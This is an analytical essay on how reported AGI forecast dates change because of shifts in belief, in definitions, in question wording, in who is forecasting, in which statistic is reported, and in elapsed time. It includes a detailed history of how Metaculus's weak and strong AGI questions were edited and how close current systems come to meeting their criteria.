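# Measuring Changes in AGI Forecasts When Definitions, Questions and Forecasters Change

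## What can change when an AGI forecast changes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the work people do, at least as well as they do it, rather than excel at one task such as chess or translation. Researchers, forecasters and company heads have been predicting when it will arrive for years. Around 2020, the commonly quoted dates were in the middle of the century or later. By 2026, many were only a few years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes this shift and gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, reports a steeper drop, from 50 years away to five years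 away over four years.

These figures may mean that people who think about AGI now expect it decades sooner than such people did six years ago. Other figures moved less. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 still put the even-odds date at 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A reported date can also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion about AI.

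### Probabilities, dates and questions

Strictly speaking, an AGI forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates for a defined event. Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected such distributions from AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The survey team fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. For machines that outperform people at every task, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, though most retellings include only the 2047 date.

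Write F(t) for the probability that the event has happened by the end of year t. A percentile is the first year in which F reaches a given level, so the 25th percentile is the year in which F reaches 25%. The median is the 50th percentile. The mode is the single most likely year, and the mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one forecaster believes the following:

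| Year of arrival | Probability | F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2035 | 25% | 55% |
| 2045 | 25% | 80% |
| 2080 | 20% | 100% |

Her mode is 2030, her median is 2035, and her mean is 0.30 × 2030 + 0.25 × 2035 + 0.25 × 2045 + 0.20 × 2080 = 2045. These span fifteen years, but a journalist could accurately report any of them as "her forecast". If she also gave some probability to AGI never arriving, her forecast would have no mean, though it would still have a median as long as that probability was below 50%.

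The other part of a forecast is the event, which a forecasting question defines through resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when the question counts as answered. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters who read them differently are in effect predicting different things, and one of them will get a bad score as a result. In its guide for question writers, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and prefers a question about the country's score in a named report on political freedom. "AGI" is similarly vague, so forecasting it requires an operationalisation, a testable stand-in for the idea.

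Forecasts use very different stand-ins for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The same person could date these two events many years apart without changing their view of the future.

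### Where the numbers come from

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest of the series in regular use. One series began in 2016. For its third round, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year and received 2,778 responses. The December 2024 survey was the fourth round. The respondents know the technology but may not be skilled at forecasting. Invitations go to recently published researchers each time, so the groups surveyed in any two rounds overlap but are not the same.

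People choose whether to forecast on open platforms, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus' AGI questions attract those who are unusually interested in AI. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, and users can revise theirs at any time while a question is open. The site combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This produces a nearly continuous record.

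A fixed panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced one such panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. By May 2026 the institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters across the first and eighth waves, but the repeated question was about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, so the matched answers don't show whether forecasts of AGI's arrival date changed. Panels can also be too small to detect even large changes reliably. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some respondents from an earlier survey. The returning group's 50% date moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

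The last source is individuals' public statements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several from November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, expected an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Such statements appear within days of news, but the speakers choose which event to forecast and when to speak, and journalists choose whom to quote.

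Sarma and colleagues find movement toward earlier dates in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power, and they argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods are probably less independent than they suggest, since Metaculus users and survey respondents can read each other's forecasts. Methods that agree on the direction of the change can also disagree on its size, and Sarma and colleagues warn that exact dates depend heavily on definition and method. Some movement has also been toward later dates. 80,000 Hours noted in February 2026 that the Metaculus median had risen by two years over the previous year.

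### Six reasons for a different number

Suppose a source's 2026 forecast gave an earlier date for AGI than its 2020 forecast. The dates can differ because forecasters changed their beliefs about the same event, because the definition, the way of asking, the statistic or the group of forecasters changed, or because time passed.

A forecast sometimes changes because the forecaster's beliefs have changed, which is how most readers interpret a new forecast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The person, the milestone and the statistic all stayed the same. One reason they gave was that Kokotajlo now thought the length of software task that AI agents can complete, which the research group METR measures, was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that he had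 cut his estimate of the task length the milestone would require from three years of human work to one.

Changes in definition are harder to notice. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the forecasts of November 2026, lists things people might be counting down to, including a system with particular abilities, some effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Yet their own review, which language models mostly drafted and people then checked, at one point describes "high-level machine intelligence" as doing most professions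 as well as a typical person. The survey it cites there required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Mixing definitions can hide a change as easily as create one. By November the AI 2027 team was forecasting a different milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher that could take over AI research, and expected it in 2027. That was about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for the Automated Coder. But thezvi quotes Eli Lifland, another member of the team, as moving his own forecast for the researcher milestone from about 2030 to 2027, a change of about three years.

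The way a question is asked can change the forecast even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years in which an event would reach given probabilities, and the other half for the event's probability by given years. For the same event, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years when respondents supplied years, but in 34 years when they supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. A later survey that used only one version would show a large change between rounds even if opinion had not changed.

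Whether a person's forecast appears to change can depend on which statistic is used to summarize it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the AI 2027 team was writing its scenario. The scenario kept the 2027 date because that was still his mode, or single most likely year. Data handling can also change the reported statistic. The 2022 researcher survey first gave 2059 as its 50% date, but Grace and colleagues later reported 2060 for the same survey after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

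A community forecast can change when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody revises a prediction. Metaculus's help pages include an example, written to explain scoring. Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins with 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws, though none of the three has revised a prediction. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's date for a weak form of AGI had moved from 2050 to January 2026 while the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. The chart of that change does not show how much came from early forecasters revising their dates and how much from newcomers arriving with shorter ones.

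A forecast can also change because time passes. The year 2050 was 30 years away in 2020 and is 24 years away in 2026, so a forecast stated in years remaining shrinks even if the expected date stays the same. A forecast stated as a calendar date avoids this effect, but its median tends to move later by a smaller amount, because each year that passes without AGI removes the earliest dates from the distribution.

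### A ten-year fall with no change of mind

An invented example combines several of these changes. In 2021, a newsletter asks five people for their median date for AI that can do every job, including physical work. They answer 2040, 2048, 2051, 2056 and 2070. The middle answer is 2051, so the newsletter prints "AGI 30 years away".

In 2025 the editor repeats the exercise. The person who said 2070 has lost interest and left, and a newcomer who has always expected 2038 has joined. The editor now considers robots a distraction and asks only about desk work. All the forecasters have always expected AI to master desk work three years before it can do every job, so their answers are 2035, 2037, 2045, 2048 and 2053. The median is 2045, and the newsletter prints "AGI 20 years away".

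| Step | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| First poll, 2021 | 2051 | 30 |
| Four years pass | 2051 | 26 |
| One forecaster leaves, another joins | 2048 | 23 |
| The question drops physical work | 2045 | 20 |

Of the ten years, four come from the passage of time, three from the new forecaster, three from the new definition and none from changed beliefs. This split is the same whichever change we count first, because every forecaster has the same three-year gap between desk work and all work. If the gap varied between forecasters, the shares for forecaster and definition could depend on the order, but the total would still be ten years.

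If the newsletter had printed calendar dates, the same answers would have shown a fall of six years. If the editor had instead made the question harder by also requiring original scientific discoveries, which everyone places ten years after the rest, the median would have been 2058 and the headline figure would have risen to 33 years. The editor can check for a change in forecasts by comparing answers to the same wording, using the same statistic and a comparable group. If the editor put the 2021 question to the four people who stayed, they would answer 2040, 2048, 2051 and 2056 again, and their median date would not change.

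## How Metaculus worded, renamed and edited its AGI questions

Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020, and others have quoted each as its AGI forecast. The first opened in January 2020. The second opened that August with harder tests, so the two are usually called the weak and strong questions. The Decoder charted the weak question, while the early-2026 date that Sarma and colleagues give fits the strong one.

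Metaculus gave the weak question a new title, and gave the strong question new tests and a shorter range of possible dates. Saved copies of the pages document some of these changes, and the rest are inferred.

### The weak question

A Metaculus user called Anthony wrote the weak question, which opened on 18 January 2020 and is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An undated copy of the Metaculus page shows the earlier title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Anthony's reasons for writing the question. He wanted to narrow the spread of dates in published surveys. In one survey, half the AI researchers gave "high level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later.

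Because AGI is hard to define, Anthony tied it to existing benchmarks. He acknowledged that this set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, about machines matching people in an adversarial test. So the event he defined was never quite the one in the surveys he hoped to sharpen. To count as AGI, a system must do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

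- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden machine and hidden people and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, with its silver award for typed conversation.
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. These problems ask what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone can't settle it, as in "The bottle didn't fit in the bag because it was too small."
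- **Mathematics.** It must match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from roughly 2015 to 2020. That was a score of 600 in 2016. The system may see only images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours' worth of real-time play.

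A single "unified" system has to do all of this. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. Anthony added this condition to rule out four specialised programs bundled together.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date the system's abilities first became public, which may be earlier than the vote.

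### How "AGI" became "weakly general AI"

A later version of the text survives in a republished copy of Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The four tests and the rules for resolving the question are the same, word for word. But the title now refers to the first "weakly general AI system", and the criteria define an "AI system" instead of "an artificial general intelligence". The passage about the difficulty of defining AGI and the lower bar is gone, in effect replaced by the words "weakly general" in the title.

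The 2020 date on that copy is the date the question opened, so it doesn't show when the title changed. The new title was in use by January 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023). Metaculus therefore renamed the question at some point in the three years after it opened.

Metaculus likely renamed the weak question because it had added the strong one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). One web address for the strong question contains the weak question's full original title. Addresses often preserve an old title after a page is renamed, so the two questions may have had identical titles for a while. If so, Metaculus would have needed to rename one of them, but this is a guess about its motive.

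The old label remained in use after the renaming. In August 2025, an address ending in "agi-arrival" still led to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), while another address for the strong question ended in "date-of-artificial-general-intelligence". The reference site Longterm Wiki has a copy of a dashboard headed "When Will We Get AGI?" that includes the weak question's forecast among others. A chart labelled "AGI" can therefore show either question. On 30 October 2025, the median was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one, a gap of five years and eight months. The line's start date can help identify the question, because a line that starts before 23 August 2020 can't have come from the strong question alone.

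The same label is also used for questions with different rules. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, a user created the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* and cited the Metaculus date for the weak question. But the market also required industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached. One trader bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" requirements. Another declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

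Renaming a question can change its forecast even if the tests stay the same, because people who respond mainly to the title, rather than reading the tests carefully, have good reason to give an earlier date once it says "weakly general". Metaculus users have disagreed about how many of them forecast the tests rather than the general idea of AGI.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, another Metaculus user, wrote the strong question. The fullest older text is a third-party copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the Metaculus criteria for a betting market on the same event. At least some people must be able to complete each of its four tests, a much higher standard of difficulty than the weak question's typical college-educated person:

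- **Conversation.** The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial", meaning that judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. One pass is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed.
- **Robotics.** Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without help. One demonstration is enough.
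- **Knowledge.** It must answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average across subjects, on a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The test, usually called MMLU, covers a wide range of academic fields.
- **Programming.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark. Only the first solution to each problem counts, so the system can't generate many and submit the best.

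The strong question also requires a single unified system to pass all four. It can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts he selects. On the weak question, the vote only settles disputes.

"Weak" and "strong" describe how hard the tests look, but meeting either question's criteria does not guarantee meeting the other's. The strong question would resolve first if a system could build the model car and pass the coding test but still needed more than 100 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters evidently think this unlikely, since they give the weak question much earlier dates, but the difference between the dates does not measure the time between successive stages of a single progression.

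### What changed after the strong question opened

The strong question opened on 23 August 2020, but parts of its text are newer. It sets a pass mark for APPS, which Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues published in 2021, and Barnett could hardly have set that mark in August 2020. The paper that introduced the knowledge test dates from September 2020, though he might conceivably have seen a draft. The robotics test calls for a "circa-2021" model car, but he might have described a car that way a few months early.

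Somebody must therefore have revised the programming test, and probably the knowledge test, after forecasting began. The Manifold copy does not record what changed or when. It is unclear what the question required in August 2020, and the earlier tests could have been easier or harder. This matters for any estimate of how far the forecast has moved since 2020, because the first forecasts may have been about a different event.

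The next change, which removed the knowledge test's 75% requirement, is better documented. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a survey of AGI questions published on 4 February 2025, quoted the test as requiring both 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The 75% requirement is absent from another third-party copy, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, captured on 26 February 2026. The site's second capture, *Metaculus AGI Question*, from 15 March, has the same wording, which makes a copying error less likely, though both captures come from one site.

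The range of possible dates also shrank. In August 2025, the strong question was due to close on 24 December 2199, and forecasters could spread their probability over dates up to then. Both Longterm Wiki captures show a range of 2020 to 2079, which suggests a new closing date around the start of 2080. At least one other edit was harmless. The link for the model car now leads to a page archived on 9 January 2025, so someone must have replaced it on or after that day.

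| Change | Before | After | When it happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question's title | "Artificial General Intelligence system" | "weakly general AI system" | January 2020 to January 2023 | Stored copies of both versions |
| Strong question's programming test | Unclear | 90% on APPS | 2021 or later | Inferred from the age of APPS |
| Strong question's knowledge test | 75% in every subject and 90% on average | 90% on average | February 2025 to February 2026 | Third-party copies of both versions |
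| Strong question's range | Ends in 2199 | Ends in 2079 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Metaculus page, then third-party copies |

### How much the knowledge-test edit could matter

Dropping the 75% requirement made the strong question easier. On a hypothetical test with ten subjects, a system that scores 93% in nine and 65% in the tenth averages 90.2%, so it fails under the old wording but passes under the new one. Every system that passed under the old wording still passes, so a consistent forecaster would forecast the same date or an earlier one.

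How much earlier a forecast should move when the 75% requirement is removed depends on the other tests, because the question resolves only once a single system has passed them all. If a forecaster expects AI to reach 75% in every subject in 2028 but doesn't expect it to build the model car until 2033, removing the requirement wouldn't change her forecast.

For a forecaster who is unsure about the order, the edit raises F(t), the cumulative probability of resolution, by

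F_new(t) − F_old(t) = P(by the end of year t, a system meets every new requirement, but none also scores 75% in every subject).

In October 2025, forecasters put the 25th percentile at October 2028 and the median at June 2033, so the cumulative probability rose by 25 percentage points over about 4.7 years, or roughly 5.4 points a year. To bring the median forward by a year, the edit would have had to add about five points to the probability of resolution by mid-2033. It would have done so only if there were about a one in twenty chance that, in mid-2033, one weak academic subject would be the only thing preventing the question from resolving.

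The true figure is probably lower. In Ånestrand's assessment of early 2025, AI was furthest from passing the robotics and programming tests. If either of those is the last test AI passes, the knowledge test doesn't affect the date. The forecast shows no obvious jump either. Its median was April 2033 in late February 2026, two months earlier than the median in October. By mid-March it had moved another seven months earlier, to September 2032, while the wording of the knowledge test stayed the same. Ordinary movement of that size in under three weeks could easily hide the effect of the edit.

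### Old forecasts under new wording

When Metaculus changes the wording of an open question, the community prediction keeps forecasts made under the old wording until the forecasters update them. For some time, the displayed date therefore mixes answers to two different questions. The chart shows one continuous line, so anyone comparing its two ends will count the effect of the edit as a change in belief.

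Mixing old and revised forecasts can produce strange results because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. For example, suppose seven forecasters have median dates of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2041 and 2050. An edit then makes the question easier to satisfy, and each would now give a date two years earlier. In this simplified example, a revised forecast counts twice as much as an old one.

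| Who has revised their forecast | Community median |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2034 |
| Only the three with the earliest dates | 2030 |
| Only the three with the latest dates | 2035 |
| Everybody | 2032 |

In this example, the edit moves each forecaster's date exactly two years earlier once they update. If the people with the earliest dates update first, the community median falls by four years, because their forecasts are now both earlier and more heavily weighted. It rises to 2032 once the others update. If the people with the latest dates update first, the median moves a year later, even though the question has become easier. Metaculus' real weights change more gradually and the strong question has about 1,800 forecasters, so the swings would be smaller, but they could still go in either direction.

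People who visit the question often are the most likely to notice an edit. If they also tend to expect AGI sooner than people who forecast once and never return, the first case in the table is more realistic. This is a plausible guess about Metaculus users, but no one has measured it on this question.

### What a shorter range does to late dates

Forecasters on the strong question have always given some probability to dates beyond the end of the range. The probability they gave to dates after 2199 was 2.3% when the question had 1,421 forecasters, 1.7% in February 2025 and 1.4% in August 2025. With a range that ends in 2079, the equivalent figure also includes the probability previously assigned to 2080 through 2199, so a forecast of AGI in 2090 can no longer be distinguished from a forecast of 2190.

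The exact amount of probability this affects is unclear. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 75% chance that the question would resolve by December 2041, so the share later than 2079 must have been between 1.4% and 25%. A reader who compared the old and new shares beyond the range might think forecasters had suddenly become more doubtful about AGI, when only the boundary had moved.

The effect on the median depends on how Metaculus converted the old forecasts. If it kept all the probability after 2079 in a single category, the median would not change, since far less than half the probability is that late. If it discarded the late probability and scaled the rest up to 100%, the median would move earlier. For example, if 15% of the probability was after 2079, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 42.5%, half of the remaining 85%. At the August 2025 rate of about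 5.4 percentage points a year, that would be about 17 months earlier.

The community median moved later by about nine months between August 2025 and February 2026. This counts against a conversion of the second kind, although forecasters' own revisions could have offset its effect. A mean is more sensitive to such a conversion than a median. If someone calculates the mean by placing the 15% late probability at 2079, when it had previously averaged 2120, the mean falls by about six years even though no one has changed their forecast.

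The range may also influence new forecasts. Someone who sees dates up to 2199 could reasonably conclude that the next century is a serious possibility, while a range that stops in 2079 suggests that it isn't. It is unknown how strongly this affects Metaculus users.

### Barnett's replacement

Barnett eventually came to think his definition was out of date. Instead of rewriting the strong question, he opened a new one with tighter wording on 19 July 2022, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). He explained briefly that it offered a "more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI".

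The strong question requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test but doesn't define what counts as passing, and it leaves Metaculus' administrators to judge whether the test was well designed. The replacement specifies that the conversation must last at least two consecutive hours, and that all the judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges must seriously try to identify the machine, and the human participants must try to show that they are human. Administrators will also try to exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest.

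The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, a fifth is one person, so the AI would pass if half the judges, asked to name the machine, picked a human instead. That threshold is fairly generous. If the AI were indistinguishable from the five people, judges would have to guess and would identify it one time in six, but Barnett's rule lets it pass even if they identify it half the time. The test's strictness comes instead from who the judges are and how hard they try.

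The new question has stricter requirements for conversation than the strong question, but it drops the tests of robotics, academic knowledge and programming, so a system that cannot control a robot could satisfy it. When 175 people had forecast on it, its median was May 2029, years earlier than the strong question's. Switching from Barnett's old definition to his new one partway through a chart would create a large shift toward earlier dates.

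Opening a separate question avoided that problem because each series kept its own definition of the event. But most forecasters stayed with the old question, which has about ten times as many participants as the replacement. The old question's wording also continued to change after Barnett had moved on from it.

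## AGI questions that existing systems almost satisfy

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the weak question's four tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the common-sense test and GPT-4 with the mathematics test. All three are OpenAI language models.

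Mollick's count is a reasonable rough guide to what AI can do. But Metaculus resolves questions according to their wording, and all three passes are debatable by that standard.

### Conversation, common sense and mathematics

The claim about GPT-4.5 presumably rests on an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported in 2025. Judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

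The weak question requires a test "of the type" that would win the Loebner silver award. The contest last ran in 2019, so nobody can win the award itself, but a short typed conversation is arguably the right type of test. Telling the system to act human matters because judges can easily identify ordinary chatbots for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, a judge who asks how to make a chemical weapon will usually get a polite refusal that few people would write. So AI has probably met this criterion, provided that the system may be told to act human.

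Mollick's claim about GPT-3 looks wrong. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored at most 77.7% on Winogrande, below the 90% pass mark. It came close to 90% only on an older, smaller set of Winograd problems, and the weak question specifies a "robust" version. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. Models trained for the benchmark had passed 90% by then, and today's general models very likely would too, but their developers now rarely report the result.

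OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section, above the roughly 600 that the weak question requires. However, OpenAI gave GPT-4 images only for the problems that required them, while the question's criteria allow only images of the pages. Current models read images well enough that this probably makes no difference.

The limit on training data is harder to meet. A qualifying system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, and old exams are widely available online. One trader on Manifold guessed that every current language model had trained on SAT questions, and doubted that any developer would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Another added that developers have a reason to keep the questions, which may improve the model. Outsiders can't check, because companies rarely publish their training data. If the criterion is read strictly, every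 leading model may fail it, however good the model is at mathematics.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map of the first level, which a player can finish after visiting as few as 15 rooms. The weak question requires all 24, so a system could complete the level and still fail. Some of the rooms it must explore are dark unless the player has found a torch.

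The game is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error because they can play for a long time without scoring any points. The usual remedy is a great deal of practice, but the weak question limits practice to 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Methods designed for this kind of game have used many more.

| | Frames | Hours of play | Information about the game |
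|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question's limit | 21.6 million | 100 | The screen |
| *TopoExplore*, budget for one run | 60 million | 278 | Includes position, room and keys, read from the game's memory |
| *Go-Explore*, exploring the first level | 1.2 billion | 5,556 | Shrunken images of the screen |

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that played a version of the game without randomness and solved the first level in 57% of its runs after those 1.2 billion frames. Game-specific knowledge cut this to 57.6 million frames, according to *TopoExplore* (2026), which tests a newer exploration method with a similar number of frames. Both figures exceed the limit, and reading the game's memory would also break the rule about visual input. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to help it plan,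 but its task is only to fetch a key and open a door in the first room.

These researchers were comparing learning methods, so their results don't show the best that a general model could do. In April 2026, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported the view of Julian Togelius and his colleagues that a language model facing an unfamiliar game would meet "almost certain failure". That view soon became outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles it scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

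Nothing in those puzzles changes until the player moves, whereas a badly timed jump in Montezuma's Revenge can kill the character. A closer comparison is the puzzle game Portal, which Astra completed that month in an experiment by an enthusiast called CozyBlaze. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game was paused while the model computed its next move. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two without the pauses. The software gave Astra the character's position as well as screenshots.

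In an equivalent run of Montezuma's Revenge, Astra would have to play without the position data. Pausing is probably acceptable, since the limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, but the criteria don't mention it. They also don't define what counts as learning. Astra's training data may include maps and walkthroughs of the game, which was published in 1984, and a developer could train a model on dozens of similar games before the 100 hours begin.

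No system appears to have publicly explored all 24 rooms under the weak question's conditions, so the criterion is untested for the best current models. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Portal run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices, or roughly $290 per hour of play. At that rate, the full 100 hours would cost about $29,000.

### One system and three judges

Mollick credited each of his three passes to a different model. The weak question requires a single system to pass all four tests, so his tally of three out of four overstates how much anyone has demonstrated. A current model might well pass all three, but someone would have to test the same model on each to show that.

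The "single unified system" clause also disqualifies the specialised game-players, because a program that has learned only Montezuma's Revenge can't explain an SAT answer. But the clause is less restrictive than it sounds. Metaculus says it is not "really meant" to require introspection, and a company could meet the wording by training one language model further on all four tasks, even if the extra training made it no better at anything else. It's less clear whether a chatbot that wrote and trained a separate game-playing program would qualify, since people would disagree about whether that was one system using a tool or two systems.

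Anthony and his two experts would have to settle such disputes, and their interpretation of the SAT condition alone could change the resolution date by years. If they waived the condition and later decided that Astra had qualified all along, the question could resolve to a date in September 2026, when OpenAI made Astra's abilities public. If they enforced it, the question might stay open until a developer trained a model without SAT exams.

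Since a credible statement from the developers is enough, a company could in principle resolve the question without publishing a test, but the statement would have to address the question's specific criteria. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes that the company has reached AGI, while leaving users to judge whether Astra qualifies. This general claim doesn't establish that Astra can explore 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

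### The strong question

Existing systems are also closer to passing some of the strong question's four tests than others. Developers have reported MMLU averages above the 90% pass mark since 2024. Few still report results on APPS, the benchmark used for the programming test, so existing systems may be able to pass that test even though no one has shown it.

Passing a test based on five minutes of typed chat is weak evidence that a system could pass a two-hour adversarial conversation that includes images and audio. Manifold's *AGI When?* records that Metaculus forecasters once gave about an 88% chance that AI would pass a demanding test of this kind before 2030, under rules from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

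AI has improved greatly at programming since Ånestrand's assessment, but there is no well-known demonstration of a general system assembling the model car or anything equivalent. A team would need a capable robot as well as a capable model, and one unified system would have to control the robot and pass the other tests. The robotics requirement is therefore likely to be met last, though the conversation test could take longer if nobody organises one.

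### Why the slowest test sets the date

When a question requires every test to be passed, it resolves on the date of the last one. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a single system can first pass each test along with all those before it, the resolution date can be no earlier than

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

Suppose a forecaster gives the following dates for tests like those in the strong question, first in 2021 and again in 2025.

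| Test | Date given in 2021 | Date given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 2035 | 2028 |
| Knowledge | 2033 | 2026 |
| Programming | 2034 | 2027 |
| Robotics | 2040 | 2040 |
| **All four** | **2040** | **2040** |

She now expects three of the four abilities seven years sooner, and her average date has fallen by more than five years, but her answer to the question hasn't changed. If she then sees an impressive robot and changes the robotics date to 2030, her answer falls by ten years at once. The chart would show no change for four years and then a sudden drop, even though most of the change in her view of AI happened during those four years.

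The Metaculus dates are consistent with this picture. In August 2025, the median for a separate question about MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was that same month. The median for the strong question was July 2032, almost seven years later. Faster progress on academic knowledge could hardly have brought the later date forward, because forecasters already expected AI to pass that test well before then.

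Real forecasters are uncertain about each date, which makes the rule less absolute. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that AI passes test i by the end of year t. The probability that it passes all of them can't exceed the smallest Fᵢ(t), and how close it gets depends on how correlated the passing dates are. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of passing the robotics test by the end of some year and a 60% chance of passing each of the other three. If she thinks the four are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 9%. If she later raises the three easier tests to 95%, the combined chance rises to 34%, even though her robotics forecast hasn't changed. If she instead thinks one general rate of progress drives all four, so that AI never passes the robotics test before the others, the combined chance is 40% both before and after.

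An early fall in such a forecast can therefore reflect progress on several tests. Once the easier tests are nearly certain to be passed, any further change has to come from the hardest one.

### When nobody runs the test

In practice there is also a fifth date, when someone carries out the demonstration. This probably matters most for the weak question, because few developers have a reason to spend time on a 1984 video game or a discontinued chatbot contest, and a company that wants publicity can announce results on newer and harder benchmarks.

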